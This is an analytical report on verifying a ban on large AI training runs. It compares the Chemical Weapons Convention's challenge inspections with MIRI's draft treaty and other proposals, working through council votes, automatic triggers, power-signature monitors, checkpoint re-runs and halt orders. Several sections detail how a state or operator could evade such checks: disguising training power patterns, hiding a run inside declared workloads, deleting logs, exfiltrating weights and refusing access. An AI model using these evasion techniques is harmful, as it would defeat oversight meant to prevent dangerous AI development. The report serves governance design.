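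In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called the proposal a work in progress and expected it to change. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the paper that followed in November, drops the Conference, keeps an Executive Council and replaces the Secretariat with a Coalition Technical Body. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and other states may join later. It can approve an inspection only by consensus. Scher and colleagues argue that these two countries lead AI development and that a small council can change the rules quickly.

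MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, describes the two-member council. That month, *Article X* on the book's website still had the majority rule. Both versions are meant as illustrations, and MIRI calls many of the numbers best guesses.

### The draft beside the Convention

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Web version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a formal question | 10 days | 36 hours to acknowledge it, 5 days to answer | 36 hours to acknowledge it, 5 days to answer |
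| Who can propose an inspection | Any member state | Any member state, or the council after analysis by the agency's staff | Any member state, or the council after analysis by the technical body's staff |
| Council vote | 31 of 41 to stop it, within 12 hours | 8 of 15 to approve it, no deadline | All members to approve it, no deadline |
| Accused state's vote on the inspection | None | Counts if it has a seat | Counts if it has a seat |
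| Access | Up to 108 hours after the inspectors land, or 27 at most declared sites | 24 hours after the agency calls for the inspection | 24 hours after the council calls for the inspection |
| Time on site | 84 hours | Not stated | Not stated |
| Final report | 30 days after the inspection | No deadline | No deadline |
| Inspections of one country | No limit | 20 a year | 20 a year |
| Finding of breach | 28 of 41 votes, no deadline | Majority, no deadline | Consensus, no deadline |

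Scher and colleagues halved the Convention's 10 days for answering a question because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five days may be too long. A government that asked a question first and then requested an inspection could wait 10 days for an answer under the Convention and five more for access. Under MIRI's draft, the same steps take

5 + 1 = 6 days,

plus however long the council needs to vote.

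The 24 hours for access start when the agency or the council calls for the inspection, so a slow journey does not postpone the deadline, whereas under the Convention it does. In the 2002 Washington exercise, the first four inspectors landed 28 hours after the Council met. Under MIRI's rule, the host's deadline to open the site would have passed four hours before they landed, and the host could not have kept the team at the airport until its equipment arrived.

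During those 24 hours, officials from another member state may inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. This is stricter than the Convention's exit monitoring, but it requires officials to be present. The agency would probably have staff nearby, since inspectors may work permanently at declared data centres. However, only the web version lets the agency's own officials carry out these checks.

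Both versions also require the inspected state and the requesting state to approve the inspectors. The agency is supposed to keep lists of approved people, which suggests that states would approve them in advance. But neither version forbids a state from withdrawing its approval once it learns of an inspection. The Convention does, and MIRI could copy that rule in one sentence.

The draft's rules for what happens once inspectors are inside are much weaker than the Convention's. It tells inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information and to pass on only what is relevant, but it has no equivalent of the Convention's rules on managed access. A government could admit inspectors on time and then close off most of a laboratory, as the host in the Washington exercise did, and the inspectors would have fewer rules to cite against it.

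The limit of 20 inspections a year, or about one every 18 days, is probably high enough for a country with a few suspicious sites, but a serious dispute over a large country with hundreds of possible sites might exhaust it. The council can raise the limit. The web version requires a majority, but under the November version an accused member could refuse the increase.

A state also cannot escape an inspection by quickly leaving the treaty. Withdrawal requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Convention, and the departing state must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips during that period.

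### A council with no deadline

Under the Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to block it within 12 hours, whereas MIRI's draft agreement requires the council to approve each inspection and sets no deadline for the vote. This makes delay far more useful to an accused state, because inspectors cannot set out until the council acts. The council may also ask for more information before it decides, with no time limit. If the council took 92 days, as the OPCW's Council did to act on the 2020 report about Syria, the six-day route would take 98 days.

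The web version's quorum makes matters worse. Ten of the 15 members must be present for the council to act, so six can prevent a vote by staying away:

15 − 6 = 9, one short of a quorum.

Voting no or abstaining would take eight members. The Iran nuclear deal avoided this problem by letting its Joint Commission decide without a quorum.

The web version already contains a rule that could close the gap. When the agency proposes a technical change, the council has 24 hours to seek consensus and must then decide by a majority of those present and voting. The rule refers only to accepting or rejecting "the changes", so it does not cover inspections. MIRI could extend it to inspections and to findings of breach.

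The draft improves on the Convention by expressly allowing its council, in Article XI, to determine that a state has violated the agreement. Lawyers have to infer that power from the Convention. The council can then order extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions, but the draft sets no deadline for its decision. Scher and colleagues took part of this procedure from the Convention's Article XIV, which lets the OPCW's Council recommend a time limit for settling a dispute. They quote that clause but left the time limit out of their own text.

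A deadline would be easier to add later under the November version, because the United States and China could amend the agreement by themselves. Under the web version, any member can block an amendment, but one recommended by the council takes effect unless a state rejects it within 90 days, so a government cannot block it simply by not responding.

### When the accused state can vote

In the November version, the United States and China can each veto an inspection of their own territory, because every council member must agree and neither the article on the council nor the article on inspections excludes an accused member from the vote. A government that keeps challenge inspectors out breaks the Convention, but under MIRI's rule a council member could lawfully block an inspection by voting against it.

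The consensus rule also seems to apply to findings of breach, so the United States or China would have to agree that it had broken the agreement. MIRI describes the council as a possible neutral arbitrator. It could play that role in a dispute between two smaller countries, but hardly in one between the United States and China, its only members. Either could also protect an ally, and a third country that asked for an inspection would have no vote.

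The web version is less exposed to this. An accused state with a seat can vote in its own favor, but to block a decision it needs seven other members to withhold their support, or five others to join it in staying away.

Scher and colleagues do not expect the council to settle everything between the two powers. Each would keep using its own satellites and spies, and the technical body would have to give both of them all its information. Article XII then allows any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project to take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. Except in emergencies, the member should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It does not need a finding of breach, so it judges its own complaint, as a state can under the snapback clause in the Iran deal, although that clause does not authorize force.

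The draft's deadlines, set in hours and days, are meant to persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they act. That is a good reason for a fast procedure, but the draft sets no date for the ruling itself. A government that suspected the other founding member would also know that no ruling could come without the suspect's consent, so it would have little reason to wait. The council reviews each Protective Action, but apparently by consensus, so a member that had ordered a strike could block any criticism of it.

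The duty to share everything could also expose whistleblowers. Under the draft, whistleblowers would get confidential channels, asylum and protection from retaliation, and the technical body must guard their identities. But it also cannot withhold any information from the American and Chinese governments. If an engineer in China reported a secret training run, the report would go to Beijing, and its details might identify the engineer even without a name. The draft needs an exception that lets the technical body withhold evidence from the state it implicates.

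The simplest way to fix the voting rule would be to exclude the accused member from the vote, as the Convention does. On a council of two, only the accuser would then vote, so the United States and China could each inspect the other on demand, up to 20 times a year. That is a lot to ask of either government, but the limit would then have the clear purpose of stopping either one from sending inspectors every day.

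### Stopping a run without a verdict

MIRI's draft also tries to make verdicts less necessary. Members have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to move every cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, into declared data centres. They must then update their registers at least every 90 days. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is forbidden, and monitoring starts at 10²². Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about a week to reach the lower threshold. To reach the higher one, they would need

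10²⁴ / (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years.

A larger undeclared cluster is a breach in itself, whatever its owner uses it for. Inspectors would only have to count the chips, and Scher and colleagues point out that anyone who walks into a large data centre would recognise it at once. The draft also presumes that unauthorised AI development above its limits aims at superintelligence. An AI council would therefore not have to judge what a training run was for, whereas the OPCW's Council has to judge what a tank of chlorine is for.

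Declared data centres face continuous monitoring. If the technical body cannot establish that the chips there are complying, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. This reverses the Convention's default, which favours the accused state. The rule is the draft's strongest idea for a fast-moving technology, because doubt about compliance is enough to stop a run. The November version weakens the rule by giving each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, which the United States or China could presumably use to keep its own chips running.

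The two versions also differ on whether a reported training run can start without a response. Members must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before starting them. In the web version, a reported run counts as approved if the agency has not responded within 30 days. The November version requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site before the run can start. This change keeps dangerous runs from being approved by default when inspectors are overworked, but it also lets either government delay the other's harmless research.

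In both versions the Director-General can change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The Director-General has no such power over inspections, although it would suit them well, because inspectors could set out at once and the council could call them back.

### Inspections without an accuser

MIRI's draft lets the agency's staff bring a suspicion to the council, but governments decide whether to send inspectors. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) proposed a treaty in which unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically. Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre published the proposal, which came out of a two-day event that April with about 60 arms control specialists, researchers and students.

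The data cover 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation in 47.4% of cases, compared with 4.9% for two-state treaties. These organisations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

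Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, which would rely mainly on continuous monitoring. They propose three layers:

- a global network that collects data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, along with whatever data operators volunteer
- on-site inspections after an anomaly or a state's request, plus routine visits to the most important data centres
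- a challenge procedure that starts automatically when computing activity looks suspicious.

The numbers support the first layer better than the third. They cover what treaties provide for, not which methods caught violators or worked quickly. Some of the groups are also very small. The data include only 99 mechanisms, so 4.9% of those in two-party treaties is four at most. The paper also says that a treaty with many members would be the first of its kind to protect states' use of satellites and similar means of surveillance, because all 10 such clauses in its data come from two-party treaties. However, Scher and colleagues cite similar language in the nuclear test-ban treaty, which has many members.

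There is a separate argument for automatic triggers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states do not request challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator, so a treaty should not depend on a government's willingness to accuse. This explains Syria fairly well, but it explains Iran in 2002 less well, because the American fear of exposing sources and inviting a request in return seems to have mattered more. An automatic trigger would also help with both of those problems, since no government would have to reveal its intelligence and the inspected state would have nobody to retaliate against.

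No treaty described here goes this far. Even the test-ban treaty, which has its own sensors, requires 30 governments to approve an inspection. A great power could also protect its ally later, when the council considers the inspectors' report.

### Who sets the trigger

Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the triggers to future work. This is a large omission, because whoever sets the thresholds in effect decides which sites get inspected. Governments will each want their own secret facilities to fall below the thresholds, and if the inspectorate sets them instead, states it inspects often will accuse it of bias.

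Some other proposals give technical bodies a comparable power. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, described in the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, countries would pause AI development when AI safety institutes determined that its risks had become unacceptable. However, the institutes would judge the state of the technology, which is less of an affront to any one government than sending inspectors to its data centre.

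As a reasonable compromise, the treaty could list the kinds of data that count and set a range for each trigger, and the inspectorate could choose the exact value within that range. MIRI's 30-day rule could apply to changes in an emergency. Publishing the exact values would help states check that the inspectorate treated them equally, but a violator would also learn how much electricity it could use without attracting attention.

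Electricity use alone would miss a lot. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 1,000 of them use 0.7 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 1,000 American homes. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, they would reach MIRI's limit in

10²⁴ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

Few grid operators would find that load suspicious in a large factory. Scher and colleagues say that satellites can recognise data centres with more than 10,000 H100s by their size, substations and heat. That leaves a wide range of smaller clusters for which the trigger would have to rely on records of chip sales and on finding chips that have gone missing from those records.

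### What false alarms cost

Suppose the inspectorate watches 500 sites and checks each one's data every week. If one check in a thousand gives a false alarm, it will have

500 × 52 × 0.001 = 26 false alarms a year.

If the system also catches two forbidden training runs a year, about 93% of its inspections will find nothing. If each inspection occupies 30 people for two weeks, including travel and the report, one team working all year could handle the false alarms. But if one check in a hundred gives a false alarm, there will be 260 a year, and the inspectorate will need ten teams, or 300 people, about three times as many inspectors as the OPCW has. If half of the sites were in one country, that country would face 130 unnecessary inspections a year, far above MIRI's limit of 20.

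AI inspectors would also be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at the leading AI developers at $500,000 to $3 million. Even at $500,000 each, the salaries of 300 inspectors would total $150 million a year. Many inspectors could do the job with less specialised skills, since counting chips does not take a leading AI researcher, but working out what the chips have computed is harder.

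*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections of data centres as feasible now, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites Brundage and colleagues, whose highest level of audit assurance combines short-notice inspections with destructive tests of sample hardware and monitoring designed to detect active deception. They do not consider that level feasible yet. Inspectors sent by an automatic trigger could therefore find a hidden data centre more reliably than they could prove what had happened in a declared one.

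The cost to the operator depends on whether the chips have to stop running. By MIRI's figures, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would cost about $310 million. If they last four years, an 84-hour halt wastes roughly $750,000 of their purchase price. A company could afford this once or twice a year. It would probably worry more about competitors learning how it trains its models.

Checking more than one source before sending a team would reduce false alarms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining inspections of suspect sites with satellite and infrared images, news reports and social media posts. But the sources need to be independent of each other. An aluminium smelter uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat, so it could set off both an electricity alarm and an infrared one. Scher and colleagues accept that inspectors might have to visit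 every smelter to make sure none hides a data centre. Giving the operator a day or two to explain an anomaly would avoid some of these visits, but it would also warn a guilty operator.

### Whether states would accept it

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats inspections of data centres as a long-term goal. It notes that the IAEA did not settle on its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding, and that Soviet objections to inspections held up arms control for much of the Cold War. It proposes limiting inspections to the largest clusters and designing them to protect trade secrets.

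But the Soviet Union changed its mind and admitted American inspectors under the missile treaty from 1988. China already accepts some inspections. *Local detours on a narrow path* notes that the IAEA carries out treaty-based inspections there alongside Chinese regulators, but doubts that those regulators would be independent enough to enforce an AI treaty on their own.

Current politics are less encouraging, as Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, reports that China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI. MIRI's November version requires the two governments to agree on every inspection. An automatic trigger would remove that requirement, but the governments would have to give up their control over inspections in advance, which might be harder.

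Governments could find an automatic trigger easier to accept in one respect, because an inspection would carry no accusation. A minister could present it as routine, like a tax audit. A state with many data centres might also prefer a published rule to a decision by a council that includes its rivals.

The source of the data may be a greater obstacle. Part of the proposed network depends on information that operators volunteer, and an operator with a secret project will not volunteer it. Governments control much of the rest, including satellite images and grid records. Open countries would supply more data than closed ones and so would set off more alarms. A government could also send the network selected satellite images of a rival's site to set off the trigger without making an accusation itself. The inspectorate would need enough sensors and satellite images of its own to check what governments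 sent it.

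## A suspected AI training run on the chemical weapons timetable

Inspectors can help to stop a forbidden training run only if they get in before it ends, whether a government or an automatic trigger sends them. The following case is hypothetical, and the calculations are this report's own. A treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft. A government suspects that a company in another member state has just started one. Each of the company's chips can perform 990 trillion operations per second, about the rating of an Nvidia H100, and achieves 40% of that in practice.

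### How far the run gets before anyone can look

As in the earlier example, the run takes 29 days on 1,000 H100s, 2.9 days on 10,000 and 7 hours on 100,000. Suppose the suspected state receives notice of an inspection as the run begins and uses every hour the rules allow. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, it must let inspectors in within 120 hours at an undeclared site and within 39 hours at most declared ones. MIRI's draft allows 24 hours from the council's call for an inspection.

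| Chips | Length of the run | After 24 hours (MIRI's draft) | After 39 hours (declared site) | After 120 hours (undeclared site) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 3% done | 6% done | 17% done |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 34% done | 56% done | Finished two days earlier |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Finished 17 hours earlier | Finished 32 hours earlier | Finished almost five days earlier |

Inspectors would enter an undeclared site before the run ended only if the run used fewer than about 5,800 chips. The limit rises to about 18,000 chips at a declared site and 29,000 under MIRI's draft. The final report would arrive on about day 39, more than nine days after the end of the 1,000-chip run, the last of the three to finish, so a council that waited for the report could only judge the runs after they had ended.

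The inspectors would probably arrive later than this, because a government rarely learns of a secret project on its first day. If it sent a clarification request and waited the full 10 days for an answer, inspectors would enter an undeclared site on day 15, when the 1,000-chip run would be half finished.

The times also depend on the kind of training run. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes ten times as long, so 10,000 chips would need 29 days and inspectors would have a good chance of finding it under way. But H100s work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would roughly halve every time in the table. MIRI's draft also sets a lower limit, 10²³ FLOP, for further training of models that existed before the treaty, and 1,000 chips would reach that in 2.9 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 existing models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, so a company would have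 many models it could train further.

The run that leaves inspectors the most time is also the hardest to discover. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, had located the data centres that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI could trace far more chips to an owner, but hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, had no known owner. A site with 1,000 chips would also be much too small for satellites to find reliably. A government would probably come to suspect such a site through an informant or sales records, perhaps weeks after the run began.

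Even once inside, inspectors cannot stop the run, because the Convention does not let them give the host orders. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that a regime that detects a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

### Counting the chips

To show that the company broke the ban, inspectors need to establish that it had enough chips, that the chips performed more than 10²⁴ operations, and that those operations were used for training.

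Counting the chips would be the easy part of an inspection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately, without new technology. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 servers. If a pair of inspectors needs two minutes per server, a team of 30 could check them all in about three hours. A site with 100,000 chips would take the same team about 28 hours, which is within the 84 hours the Convention allows.

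At an undeclared site, inspectors might only need to count the chips, because under MIRI's draft a hidden cluster is itself a breach. If they got in after a 2.9-day training run had ended, they would be too late to stop the model from being trained, but they could still report a violation. At a declared site the chips are lawful, so inspectors have to find out what the chips were used for.

### Adding up the computation

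A chip count shows only what a site could have done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a method called compute accounting, in which inspectors measure how many hours the chips were active, for example with electricity meters on the servers. The operator then declares the computing jobs it ran, and the inspectors check whether those jobs account for the measured hours.

Testing the alibi is difficult because a chip's useful output can range from less than 1% to about 90% of its maximum, depending on the job and on how well engineers have set it up. A 10²⁴ FLOP run in this example uses about 700,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the forbidden run would take up about 10% of them. Suppose inspectors assume that the declared work ran at 40% of the chips' maximum speed when it really ran at 45%. The declared work would then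 have needed only

40 / 45 = 89% of the hours they credit to it,

and the other 11% would be enough for the run. With 100,000 chips, the same run takes up only 1% of the month. Large sites are therefore much harder to clear of suspicion, although counting their chips is just as simple.

Governments, not engineers, would have to decide how much unexplained chip time to tolerate. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The talks failed, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

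### Showing that it was training

Data centres also use AI chips for inference, running a finished model to answer users' requests. Much of the recent research uses electricity measurements to try to tell training from inference, because a sensor outside the chip does not depend on the operator's software.

When thousands of chips train one model together, they calculate at full power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a whole data centre could pick up this rhythm. In simulations, the meter detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes when the operator did not try to hide them. Over a full day, it detected at least 87% of the runs that used the most effective disguise tested. In small-scale training, an operator using that disguise needed 93% to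 267% more computation to get an equally good model. If the same held for large runs, a run of 2.9 days would take about 5.6 to 10.7 days, which would give inspectors more time to reach it.

However, the meter detects a regular rhythm, and some other work has a similar rhythm. The data also came from a model of a data centre, not a real one.

Sensors on individual chips measure the computation more directly. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) collected 1,610 recordings from a probe on one chip's power supply, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. In 680 of the recordings, the chip was running work designed to mislead the probe. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead trained a monitor only on permitted work. The monitor detected all 188 periods of hidden training in the test, typically within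 three seconds.

Kimpson's three-second delay is far shorter than the Convention's 120 hours, but it comes from a test with one chip and a small model. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 separate monitors would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day. Real training would normally affect many chips at once, so comparing their signals should remove most of these false alarms.

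The larger problem for a challenge inspection is that someone with access to the chips must record the permitted work beforehand. Kimpson found that if the recording is faulty, the monitor can miss training without giving any warning. Inspectors entering an unfamiliar site would have no such recording, and if the run had ended the day before, they would have nothing to measure. These sensors suit declared sites, where the inspectorate can install them long before anyone makes an accusation.

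### Re-running the work

Once a training run has finished, inspectors depend on records. The most useful are checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters that developers save at intervals during training. An inspector who has two successive checkpoints, the training data and the code can repeat the training from the first checkpoint and see whether the result matches the second.

The company is unlikely to volunteer checkpoints from a forbidden run, so inspectors would mostly use this method to test its account of its lawful work. *SciCheck (2026)* shows how to limit the amount of training that must be re-run. The developer regularly publishes a hash of its checkpoints, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files. The checker then re-runs only a random sample of segments. If one segment in 20 were false, checking 60 would give a 95% chance of finding at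 least one.

An older proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), would keep part of the record on the chips, which would log fingerprints of the model as they trained it. Inspectors would compare these with the operator's declared history. They would need to examine only enough chips to find one from each large run. If 1,000 of a site's 10,000 chips had taken part, a random sample of 44 would include at least one of them 99% of the time. If the same 1,000 chips were at a site with 100,000, the sample would need to be about 460. This works only if the chips were already keeping logs during the run and the operator cannot alter them unnoticed.

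Re-running 1% of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run on 100 chips would take about 70 hours. That barely fits into an 84-hour inspection but is well within the 30 days the Convention allows for the final report.

The inspectors would need to do this in a data centre that both sides trust, because the company would not want its model on a rival's machines and the inspectors would not trust the company's own. Scher and Thiergart call such a data centre "a tall order" and expect most of the methods they reviewed to need years of development. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent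 technical way to check the training figures that companies report.

Treaty designers have paid more attention to getting inspectors into sites than to re-running declared work. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include challenge inspections, but only three include re-runs.

### When the computers are the evidence

The Convention's rules on managed access would make all of this harder. Part X of its Verification Annex, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets a host cover "computer or electronic systems" and log computers off before inspectors see them. That is reasonable at a chemical plant, where the evidence is mostly in tanks, pipes and drains and the computers may hold unrelated trade secrets, but in a data centre the computers are the evidence. A host could admit the team at hour 108, show it covered servers and dark screens,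 and cite the rule that allowed this.

The host's duty to clear up the suspicion in some other way would not help much. Looking under a cover may settle doubts about a storage tank, but a server just used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. The host would have to offer data instead, and the Convention leaves the two sides to negotiate which data.

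Some forms of managed access would work well in AI inspections. A host could let inspectors choose which halls to enter, as the British did with their bunkers. This would work for counting chips if the halls were alike. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a counterpart to the limits on chemical analysis, a test that examines the company's files in a secure system and reports only whether they comply. The test would reveal very little of what the files contain, but like the software in the 2002 Washington exercise, it could miss anything its designers had not thought to look for.

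Daley points out that an inspector who checks a training run could also learn real secrets, such as how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites are used for military work. He wants systems that separate the finding on compliance from all other information and let the inspected country check what inspectors have kept. He concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state.

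An AI treaty should therefore specify what a host may not hide from inspectors. Chip numbers, power records and fingerprints of past work are the obvious candidates, because inspectors could learn a lot from them about compliance and fairly little about how to build a model. The host could keep its code, data and parameters hidden unless the first set of records was inconsistent. This rule would give inspectors specific records to demand within their 84 hours, although even power records would reveal something about a military site.

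### Evidence that does not wait

Experts accepted the Convention's five-day delay partly because traces of chemical weapons production are so hard to remove. Digital records are easier to destroy. An operator can erase a file in moments, and routine systems overwrite old logs even when no one means to hide anything. If no copy exists elsewhere, inspectors may find nothing comparable to the residue in a washed reaction vessel.

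The Convention's exit monitoring would not help much either, because it covers vehicles. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A single 100-gigabit connection, a common size at the edge of a data centre, could carry it in

(200 × 10⁹ × 8) / (100 × 10⁹) = 16 seconds.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a digital equivalent of watching the gate, a device that would record a fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre over its network. Inspectors could later pick records at random and require the operator to produce the original data, which would go to a secure facility for checking. They calculate that 3,200 such checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that had misreported one record in a thousand.

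One estimate is that a demonstration device would take a small team of engineers a few months to build. The device would make it harder to take a secret model out of the building, but would not directly prevent the training. It depends on the site being physically monitored and the operator having kept the original data. Like the electricity sensors, it has to be in place before the run.

Some evidence lasts longer, such as employees' memories of what they worked on. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The paper suggests that staff regularly make private visits to an office the inspectors control, so that nobody can tell who has reported something. Under the Convention's managed access rules, by contrast, inspectors would probably have to negotiate for interviews after they arrived.

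### Continuous monitoring

Inspectors cannot reliably arrive before a training run on a large cluster ends, so the most direct remedy is to keep instruments at declared sites all the time. A meter that raised an alarm within five minutes would catch a seven-hour run when it was about 1% complete. To act on the alarm in time, the inspectorate would still need staff nearby or a way to have the chips switched off.

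Security is the strongest objection to a continuous record, which shows much more than a single visit, such as how often a laboratory starts new experiments and how often its equipment fails. Daley warns that a rival could store the data and analyse them years later with better AI. Governments would respond by releasing less data, which would leave more doubt about compliance and lead the other side to demand more access.

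To reduce the problem, MIRI's draft allows lighter human access and more automated checks at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues admit that other members might see this as unfair. A country with large military data centres would face lighter human inspection at the sites its rivals worry about most.

The cost should be easier to manage, at least for simple meters. But monitoring declared sites would not cover undeclared ones, where inspectors could still take up to 120 hours to arrive.

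### An order to keep records

A preservation order would forbid the host from deleting or altering relevant records once it received notice. The order could cover job logs, checkpoints, electricity readings and network records. In the example, if the host obeyed, the order would protect evidence of the seven-hour run for the five days before inspectors got in.

Nobody could check that the operator of an undeclared site had obeyed an order to preserve records, and the order would tell the host exactly what the inspectors want. A permanent duty to keep records would be better, with the operator sending digital fingerprints of them to the inspectorate as it creates them. The operator could still destroy a record, but inspectors would know that the record had existed.

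Saving a 200-gigabyte checkpoint every hour of the 29-day run would take about 140 terabytes of storage, which would cost roughly $6,300 at the drive price that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses. Storing the extra data needed to restart training from each checkpoint would make the cost several times higher, but still trivial compared with the price of the chips.

Privacy is a better reason to object. The records may include patients' data, customers' conversations or classified material, and some AI companies promise business customers not to keep any of their data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests limiting this risk by storing data for a short time, perhaps only days when nothing looks wrong. That would be too short on the Convention's timetable, because inspectors who came after a clarification request could need records at least 15 days old. *SciCheck*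 has the same problem, because developers delete the segments that the checker has not drawn, which saves space in routine checks but leaves less to examine if someone becomes suspicious later.

A sensible rule might have companies keep fingerprints and power readings for a year or more and sensitive contents for a month or two. Once a dispute begins, an order could extend these periods. A company that deleted data on schedule before the order should not be penalized.

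### A halt until inspectors have looked

Preserving records helps inspectors decide whether there was a breach, but it does not stop the training. To stop it, the treaty would have to let someone order the chips shut down, or at least the suspicious job halted, while inspectors travelled. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls this a precautionary pause and reserves it for extreme cases. In MIRI's draft, the technical body can pause a declared run that shows worrying abilities, and a member that discovers a forbidden run must halt it. But the draft's article on challenge inspections does not require the chips to stop during the 24 hours before access.

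If the host obeyed at once, a halt order would change the result in every row of the table. Even the 100,000-chip run would stop as soon as the notice arrived. The order would have to come before anyone had proof, but comparing the two possible mistakes favours a short halt even on fairly weak evidence. A company halted wrongly loses time and money but can restart from its last checkpoint, whereas a forbidden run that is allowed to continue will produce a model, and copies of it may spread.

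The cost grows quickly with the size of the site. At an undeclared site, a halt that lasted from notice until the end of the inspection would take

120 + 84 = 204 hours, or 8.5 days.

Idling 10,000 chips for that long would cost about $4 million, and idling 100,000 would cost about $41 million, at the rental price of $2 an hour per chip that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* assumes. Customers who rely on the service would suffer too. If the halt continued until the final report, the larger site would lose about $185 million. A halt should therefore end with the inspection unless the inspectors find a reason to extend it, and it should exempt work they can verify as harmless.

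A rival could also abuse the rule. If all 20 of the yearly inspections that MIRI's draft allows fell on the same company and each brought an 8.5-day halt, the company would be shut for 170 days. Making the accuser pay for an unfounded halt would discourage this, though a rich government might willingly pay $41 million to delay a competitor. Limiting the number of halts at any one site would be more reliable.

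A halt can also destroy evidence. Chips lose the contents of their working memory when the power goes off, so the order should require the operator to save the state of every running job first. At a hidden site, the order depends on the cooperation of the people who set it up. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as a dependable last resort, but only for chips already in monitored facilities.

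### When the host refuses

A violator may refuse access rather than be found out, as the Washington experts expected in 2002. Refusal would be less attractive if the council could treat it as evidence of a breach, a rule called an adverse inference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nuclear inspectors have a similar practice. The rule would suit digital evidence well, because a host could not benefit simply by keeping the team out until the records were gone.

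How much a refusal proves depends on what else the site does. Suppose the council thinks a breach as likely as not, and that a guilty host would refuse access nine times out of ten. If an innocent commercial site would refuse one time in ten, a refusal raises the probability of a breach to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%.

If the site also does secret military work and an innocent host would refuse six times in ten, the probability rises only to 60%. These rates are invented, but a council that applied the same presumption to both sites would sometimes punish a state for protecting a legitimate secret.

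Treating every delay as a refusal would also be unfair, because a company might challenge a search in court on constitutional grounds while its government was trying to let the inspectors in.

The treaty could avoid much of this by treating refusal only as a breach of the duty to give access, without presuming that the company trained a forbidden model. Inspectors can report a refusal as a plain fact. The chips would stay off until the host let the team in or proved its case another way. A government could still protect a genuine secret, but it could not use the chips in the meantime.
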